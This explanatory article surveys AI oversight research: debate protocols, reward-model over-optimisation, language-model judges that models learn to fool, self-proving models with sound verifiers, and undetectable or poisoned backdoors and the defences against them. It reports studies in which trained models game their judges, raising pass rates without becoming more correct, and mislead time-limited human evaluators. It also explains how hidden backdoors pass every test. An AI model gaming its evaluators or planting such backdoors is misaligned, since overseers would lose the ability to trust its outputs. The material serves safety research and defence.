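In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras respond by giving up the repeated splitting. Alice has to write out her complete argument in steps small enough for a human to judge. Bob can then go through the steps and point to a faulty one, which the judge checks. Alice can no longer make the false argument about the 600-digit number, because it would take far more steps than anyone could write.

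Under the theorem, the side arguing for the right answer has a higher expected payoff than its opponent, even when it is limited to a feasible amount of computation and the opponent is not. This holds only for problems that have a complete argument of manageable length, a narrower class than PSPACE.

The main objection is the amount of work this takes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a large software change. Whoever wrote the change would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The original game was attractive because the debaters could focus on one disputed detail and leave the rest unwritten.

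### Putting probabilities on the steps

In prover-estimator debate, Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Instead, he estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses if she is wrong. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judges the final subclaim. Each round also tests whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his previous one.

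Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob says that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be it. This implies that Alice's overall claim is false, although each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If she picks one and says 90% is too low, her expected gain is

$$0.9\times(1-0.9)+0.1\times(0-0.9)=0.$$

Hiding the flaw from Bob no longer helps her, because she doesn't know where it is either.

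The guarantee for truthful claims assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in her own argument and that the argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, at every split, the conclusion drawn from the subclaims' answers is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has $\rho=4$, because at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has $\rho=10$, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

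If an argument is unstable, Alice may lose even though she is right. Soundness doesn't need stability, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims, and mathematical proofs are the obvious casualty. (An early version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. The 2026 revision corrects this.)

The equilibrium theorem also requires great precision. Let $d$ be the number of times the argument splits. Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim on all but a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, and her argument is stable on all but the same fraction. Then she answers correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$ in every prover-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, including approximate equilibria in which the players' payoffs are within $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of the best they could achieve. For an argument of 100,000 elementary steps, split ten ways five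 times, with $\rho=4$ and $\epsilon=1\%$, that tolerance is $0.01/4^6$, or about two millionths. The largest reward in a single round is close to 1, so ordinary training noise could easily exceed the tolerance.

Bob may also need enormous resources. The paper describes his effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on the size of his strategy is of order

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},\qquad \eta=\frac{\epsilon}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

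where $q$ is the number of subclaims per split and $n$ the length of the input. In the same example, ignoring the constant factor, this is more than $10^{22}$ operations per bit of input, and each operation may consult Alice's model. This is an upper limit, and a much smaller Bob might do. But the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, which nobody could run in practice, so it gives no assurance that training would find him.

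The guarantee also concerns only average payoffs. It gives Alice a reason to learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't let the judge safely accept or reject a single claim from an unknown prover. It also assumes that the human answers at the bottom are right. The paper leaves to future work protocols that tolerate systematic human errors, which a prover optimised against the judge would learn to exploit.

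## Fixed language-model judges and reward models under optimisation

In debate, the prover faces a rival whose role is to expose false arguments to a fixed judge. Developers often train language models against a fixed judge without this protection. They train a judge or a reward model (a network that scores answers, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers), fix its weights, and optimise another model to score well. In game terms, the prover moves towards a best response while the verifier stays fixed, which is the situation the frozen-verifier test creates deliberately.

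### How the score and the quality come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They had it label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels.

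They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score then follows

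$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $d^2=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$.

If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. The gold score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta=1$.

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold score |
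|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues settled on the real formula after seeing data only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ well.

For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must grow as the answers become more unusual. Random noise would not be enough. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point better on average, and one that scores 4 points above average is 2 points better. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but stronger selection always improves true quality. Errors can grow if, for example, longer answers were better in the training data,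 because the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of $\beta$, which fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimisation.

One of their prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Given ten answers, a small proxy picked the sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Given 100, it picked a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. (At 30,000 it picked a pothole, which the gold model liked better than the sponge. The smooth curve only appears when one averages over many prompts.)

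They also warn that their models were not capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and that the formulas may not hold for models that are.

### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that quality rises and then falls.

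Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a given prompt makes a share $p$ of all answers relevant. If $M$ comparisons are available and the KL divergence is at most $K$, the expected gain in true quality is at most

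$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

however the developer uses the comparisons. With $p=1$ and a large $K$, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most $3.8\sigma$, and 300,000 allow at most $5.2\sigma$. Five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The best gold score grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The law describes average quality, so it does not limit how often a judge accepts a wrong answer.

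Gao and colleagues' reward models output only a number, but many current judges write out a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, some after reasoning and others immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold standard on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the models trained against the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating. In a separate comparison, training against a reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than training against the same judge saved later, at 82.3%.

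Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how robust a judge will be under optimisation. Judge size was a better guide, since larger judges generally trained better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less reliable than the seven-to-one count suggests. The gold standard was a language model that also answered immediately, so it may share the immediate judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred those by the immediate judges' writers in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the immediate judge's writer at its peak began with the same line.

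### Wrong answers with plausible explanations

A judge can become more likely to accept a wrong answer even when no model has been trained against it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges saw each answer alone and then with various explanations written by GPT-5.4 mini.

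On average, the judges accepted 58% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 70% with a plain explanation. The rate was also 70% when the explanations used deliberate persuasion techniques. Acceptance of right answers rose as well, from 77% to 87%, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, without clearly changing their ability to tell right from wrong.

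| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no explanation | Wrong answers accepted, plain explanation | Right answers accepted, plain explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33% | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59% | 82% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82% | 86% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 73% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59% | 65% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 32% | 89% |

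The smallest judge accepts right and wrong answers almost equally often once they come with an explanation. Beyond that, larger models are not consistently better. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model accepts fewer wrong answers than its 8-billion-parameter model, but also fewer right ones. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accept fewer wrong answers with an explanation than without one.

Other studies also disagree about whether larger models are harder to fool. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on legal decisions and found larger ones far harder to persuade in two-party exchanges. When the judge had to weigh competing arguments, some of the smallest models were also hard to persuade, apparently because their decisions were more random. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that larger judges are often easier to fool with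 answers that contain no solution. Persuasion can also have only a small effect. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive wording in mathematics solutions raised the scores given by GPT-4o, the most robust judge in the study, by at most 4.2%.

Even good judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers rather than by rejecting correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting wrong answers accounted for 60–65% of the three best judges' errors. Elasky and colleagues saw the same tendency in strong judges, except when the judge had no argument to read and had to work out the answer itself.

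### Wrong answers from a model trained against the judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics by rewarding answers that the same model, acting as judge, marked correct. The judge never saw the known answers. Zhou used them only to measure true accuracy, not in training.

On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other judges mark the same answers, without any further training:

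| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |

The larger Qwen judges did better than the small one, but even the largest accepted three quarters of the wrong answers. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers, so the trained model had not merely learned to exploit a quirk of its own judge. As a control, Zhou ran the same training with true correctness as the reward, and the judge's inflation did not appear.

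Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. Low accuracy allows a larger failure, because the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model reasoned normally and got 84% right, the gap could be at most 16 points and was 9. With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the failure appeared in only three of five training runs.

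Selection alone has a similar effect. When Zhou let a judge choose among 16 candidate programs on programming problems, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

A study of short factual answers found less carry-over to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer a question or say "I don't know", using language-model judges as the reward. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the models had mostly memorised particular errors. Short factual answers leave little room for persuasive argument, which may be why the models didn't learn a more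 general way to fool the judge.

The judges' wrongful rejections spread much further. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Its student then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by setting the twelve verdicts by hand. In one version of the experiment, refusals rose from 5% with all twelve answers accepted to 90% with all twelve rejected. A fixed judge can therefore damage completeness as well as soundness, and in this case overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the damage to completeness.

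### Retraining, co-training and voting

The obvious repair is to retrain the judge on the answers that fooled it. Gao and colleagues derive the possible gain from their formula. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\,d\log k.$$

Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same benefit, so the benefit per stage shrinks. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that distances add up, and it was not tested. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

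Retraining can fix known weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that judges trained on examples of empty answers became highly resistant to them, but resistance to a known attack doesn't show what weaknesses a new optimiser would find. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports a more direct test. Researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning against a hardened judge, and the average number of wrong answers accepted during training fell from 655 to 42.

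Rewriting the judge's instructions takes fewer resources than retraining it but may achieve little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) revised a code-quality judge over six rounds and compared its scores with expert labels for 54 repositories. Stricter definitions and added verification steps made no clear difference. Only the last round, which required the judge to write its reasons before its score, made a clear difference. Exact agreement with the expert labels rose by 9.3 percentage points, to 52%.

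Training the generator and the judge together repairs the judge continuously, because each new trick the generator finds becomes training data for the judge. *SPC*, the game over single reasoning steps, uses this method but reports no test of the final critic against a newly trained generator. Using one model for both roles does not by itself protect the judge. Zhou's model wrote and judged the answers, but training rewarded only the writing, and nothing corrected the judging.

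Voting could help if the judges make different mistakes. In Zhou, an answer passed only if judges from three model families all accepted it. Given the rates in the table above, judges with independent errors would have passed 24% of the wrong answers before training and 47% after. They actually passed 44% and 55%, so their errors overlapped, and training made all three accept more wrong answers.

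Zhou also ran the optimiser against the ensemble itself, using its unanimous verdict as the reward, and the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge that had no part in the reward accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. Yue and Vance also trained students against a majority vote of five judges, and those students refused 85% or 95% of the former-state capitals they knew, depending on the student model. Zhou notes that earlier work found that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it.

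The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to solve the problem itself. On a 128-problem subset, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou then hid the candidate answer until the judge had solved the problem, and used the judge's verdict as the training reward. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

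The reason is simple. A judge that settles on its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, so

$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted}\;\le\;1-\text{judge's own accuracy},$$

with the judge's accuracy measured on the problems where the candidate is wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, which gives a ceiling of roughly 7%, and no amount of persuasion can raise it.

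But this protection requires a judge that can solve the problem alone. When a weaker judge with 1.7 billion parameters had to commit to its own answer first on the programming task, the gap between its pass rate and the true one grew from 59 to 64 points. This could explain why Cai and colleagues found that solving first gave limited help, since their judges answered 52% of the questions correctly on average. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly. It resembles the verifier that satisfies the OpenAI study's theorem by working out the right answer and ignoring the argument, so it doesn't help with questions the judge can't solve.

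### People as fixed judges

Replacing the model judge with a person does not remove the problem. Gao and colleagues note that human labellers sometimes prefer an outcome that only appears to match what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on question answering and programming. After training on an imperfect reward, the models became better at persuading time-limited evaluators that wrong answers were right. The researchers then repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people evaluate the results on 160 questions. The answers became more accurate, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less than under the imperfect reward. In question answering, the explanations were often unconvincing and people tended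 to choose "unsure". In programming, people became more confident and better calibrated.

Like Zhou's control, this suggests that the main cause is the reward rather than training in general. It also shows that correct answers are not always easy to check. The model had no incentive to explain its answers well, so people could not always recognise the improvement.

Other human studies tested possible protections, including legibility training in the OpenAI study and debate in the study by Carro and colleagues. People's accuracy improved in both, but neither study trained its models against the people who judged them.

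Running an optimiser directly against people would be slow. The main training runs of Raychev and colleagues used 192 prompts per step for about 460 steps, or some 88,000 comparisons. One person would need about 1,100 hours to judge them at 45 seconds each, the time limit in the OpenAI study. Researchers therefore usually optimise against a learned stand-in for people and then measure how well the result misleads actual people. This test misses any weakness that people have but the stand-in lacks, so it can underestimate what direct optimisation would find.

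## Checkers that are proved sound instead of trained

Training a model against a fixed judge is risky because the judge has errors for the model to find. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, avoid this by not training the verifier at all. Their verifier is an ordinary algorithm with a mathematical proof of soundness, and only the prover learns. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2025 under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.)

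The model receives an input $x$, commits to an answer $y$, and then has to convince the verifier that $y$ is right. Let $\delta$ be the verifier's worst-case soundness error. The model is "self-proving" with error $\varepsilon$ if, on an input drawn from some distribution, it gets its answer accepted with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. In a lecture, Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, sets the consequence as an exercise:

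$$\Pr[\text{right}]\;\ge\;\Pr[\text{accepted}]-\Pr[\text{accepted but wrong}]\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon-\delta.$$

The model's error $\varepsilon$ is an average over inputs and depends on how well training went, but the bound $\delta$ on the verifier's error holds for every input and every prover, including one that an attacker has swapped in. If training goes badly, the user gets fewer accepted answers, but those answers are no less trustworthy.

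### Training only the prover

Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. They prove that this produces a self-proving model with expected error at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{4\,C^2B_1^2B_2^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where $C$ is the largest number of tokens the prover sends in a conversation, $B_1$ limits how sharply the model's log-probabilities change with its weights, and $B_2$ limits the size of the weights. Halving the length of the proofs therefore cuts the number of samples in this bound to a quarter. The theorem assumes that the probability of reproducing an honest transcript is a concave function of the weights, so that gradient ascent can't get stuck on a lower peak. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this.

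The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no honest prover to imitate. The model generates its own conversations, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. The verifier must accept some of them from the start, so Amit and colleagues suggest beginning with transcript learning. They show in the 2024 paper that the updates point in the right direction on average, but leave a proof of convergence to later work.

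This second method is the same as the frozen-verifier test with a retrained prover. When Zhou's model was trained this way against a language-model judge, it passed more often but did not become more accurate. With a sound verifier, the pass rate can exceed the accuracy by at most $\delta$, so further optimisation can't keep raising the pass rate without also raising accuracy.

### A certificate that no optimiser can forge

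The experiment used the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159 it is 53. As a certificate, the prover sends two integers $z_0$ and $z_1$, here 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

1. The claimed answer divides both numbers. Here $212=4\times53$ and $159=3\times53$.
2. The certificate produces the claimed answer. Here $1\times212-1\times159=53$.

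A dishonest prover may send any pair of integers it likes. It can pass one check with a wrong answer, but not both:

| Claimed GCD | Divides both numbers? | Can any certificate produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Yes | Yes, $1\times212-1\times159$ |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 106 | No, it doesn't divide 159 | Yes, $2\times212-2\times159$ |
| 51 | No, it divides neither | No |

Let $g$ be the true GCD of $x_0$ and $x_1$. An answer that passes the first check is a common divisor, so it can't be larger than $g$. Since $g$ divides both numbers, it divides every sum $z_0x_0+z_1x_1$, so an answer that passes the second check is a multiple of $g$. The only positive number that meets both conditions is $g$.

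This argument doesn't depend on the prover's intelligence or computing power, or on how it searched for its message. Message optimisation against this verifier would fail on every false claim, because no message can make the verifier accept one. The verifier also does less work than if it computed the GCD from scratch. It needs two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, however long the prover took to find the certificate.

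Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with about 6 million parameters, to compute the GCD of two numbers up to 10,000. Such a model is right more than 99% of the time when trained on answers alone. After transcript learning, their model gave the right answer with a valid certificate on 60.3% of test pairs, and the right answer with an invalid certificate on another 38.5%. The verifier rejects that 38.5% along with the 1.2% of answers that were wrong, so someone relying on it would have to discard both.

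Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the certificate, to the training data removed most of that loss, and the model proved 96.7% of its answers. Models trained on examples cut off after a given number of steps also succeeded on pairs that needed more, so they had not simply learned to carry out the steps shown.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The GCD check printed in the paper has a small gap because it doesn't require the answer to be positive. A prover could claim that the GCD of 212 and 159 is −53 and send the coefficients −1 and 1. Both checks would pass, since −53 divides both numbers and $-212+159=-53$. Adding the condition $y>0$ fixes this. Testing with honest provers could not have revealed the problem. The soundness proof didn't expose it either, because the printed theorem omits the same condition.

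More serious gaps arise when the formal statement leaves out something people take for granted. Suppose a developer wants a sorting program and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. An optimiser rewarded for accepted proofs may well find such a program first, because it is the easiest to prove correct. A better verifier would not help, because the proof is valid. The developer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

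With a sound checker, the main risk is therefore a wrong statement rather than a wrong argument. This is often an improvement, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof and a person can read it carefully. But no theorem guarantees that the statement matches what the person meant, and the untrusted prover should not choose it unsupervised. Many claims, such as that a summary is fair or a plan is wise, have no formal statement to check.

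Mathematics is the field where people can most often write such a checker, and AI systems now produce mathematics in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The rest were ordinary written proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

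People found the first errors within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Neither news report mentions whether the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean versions, but a false step of this kind could not pass Lean's check, assuming Lean's own code is correct.

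Lean can still accept faulty statements and hypotheses, such as a theorem with an extra hypothesis that makes it trivial, or a definition that differs from the usual one. For Lean's natural numbers, $3-5$ and $7/0$ are both 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean. The reports of the corrections describe no Lean theorem in the release that went wrong in this way. Mathematicians still have to compare each formal statement with the claim in the manuscript and judge whether the result is new and important. For the unformalised results, they also have to check the argument, and a persuasive error could mislead them as easily as any other reader.

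### Backdoors that pass every test

A trained verifier has no proof of soundness, so its users must rely on tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what any such test can show about a model someone else has trained.

They give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. Formally, the company produces a classifier $\tilde h$, a key, and a procedure that uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby $x'$ with $\tilde h(x')\ne\tilde h(x)$.

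The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell $\tilde h$ from a classifier $h$ that came from honest training. For every efficient test $T$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[T(\tilde h)\text{ passes}]-\Pr[T(h)\text{ passes}]\bigr|\;\le\;\text{a negligible amount},$$

where "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of construction, which differ in how much the examiner may inspect:

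| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two methods that use a layer of random features |
| The examiner may | Try any inputs and see the outputs | Also read the weights, the training data and the random numbers used |
| Cryptographic assumption | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard for one method, sparse PCA for the other |

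In the first construction, the company adds a component that checks the input for a hidden digital signature and changes the output if the signature is valid. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. An examiner who has seen some doctored inputs still cannot make a new one.

In the second, the company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern, and telling this distribution from a truly random one would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. (Continuous Learning With Errors is such a problem, and its difficulty rests on that of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.)

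### What follows for a verifier

A verifier is a classifier whose input is a claim and a message. If its supplier has planted a signature backdoor, someone with the key can get a false claim that the verifier rejects accepted by slightly altering the input. A test that retrains a prover against the frozen verifier uses only the verifier's outputs. For any feasible running time, it would give essentially the same result as on the clean verifier, because a different result would reveal the backdoor, and no feasible test of the outputs can do that.

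So for a verifier of unknown origin, passing such tests is no evidence against a backdoor of this type. The theorem doesn't show that any particular verifier has one. The likelihood of a backdoor depends on who trained the verifier and what they stood to gain from adding one.

Access to the weights may help an examiner find a backdoor, because the second construction covers only random-feature methods. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training algorithms allow equally well-hidden backdoors, so their 2022 theorems don't show that a backdoor in a language-model verifier can be hidden from an examiner who reads its weights.

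We can't infer from this how weak a verifier is if its users trained it honestly themselves, with their own random numbers. It might accept many false claims or very few. Its weaknesses arose by accident, so cryptography gives no reason to think they are hard to find, and attacking it is still worthwhile. But a failed attack is, as usual, only limited evidence that the verifier is robust.

Honest developers may still train on data that somebody else has corrupted. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this kind of attack is weaker. If the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the examples' labels, then any training that installs the rule is also a way to learn it from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule, so it can't be both installable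 and cryptographically hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a trigger that depended on one secret position became easier to reconstruct as it became easier to install. With a rule designed to be cryptographically hard, installation and reconstruction both stayed at chance.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, whose second construction works through the random numbers. It also concerns only reconstructing the rule, and the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger it. A defender who only suspects a backdoor may have no inputs that trigger it.

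### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues considered several defences against backdoors in 2022. The supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm on random numbers chosen by the customer, but this works only if the customer knows which algorithm to ask for. The customer could train the model a little further, but signature backdoors can survive this. Adding noise to the inputs can disrupt a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

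Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which they compare to washing one's hands, because washing removes germs without anyone having to see them. They base it on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, one picks a random $u$, uses $P$ to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses $P$ again to add the two results. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of error, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if $P$ always gets $x+y$ itself wrong.

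The same idea works on a backdoored model, because the defender replaces the input that the attacker prepared with random inputs that the attacker can't control. The attacker also can't corrupt the model on most inputs without making it visibly inaccurate. But the defender needs a rule for working out the answer to one input from the answers to others. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves that this is possible when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a "Fourier-heavy" Boolean function, such as a shallow decision tree or a function of only a few input variables. No such structure is known for the problem of judging whether a written argument supports its conclusion.

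Even where the method applies, it guarantees only that the verifier's answers are accurate on average and essentially the same as those of a model trained without the attacker. The verifier can still make all the mistakes that remain after honest training, so the method doesn't make it sound.
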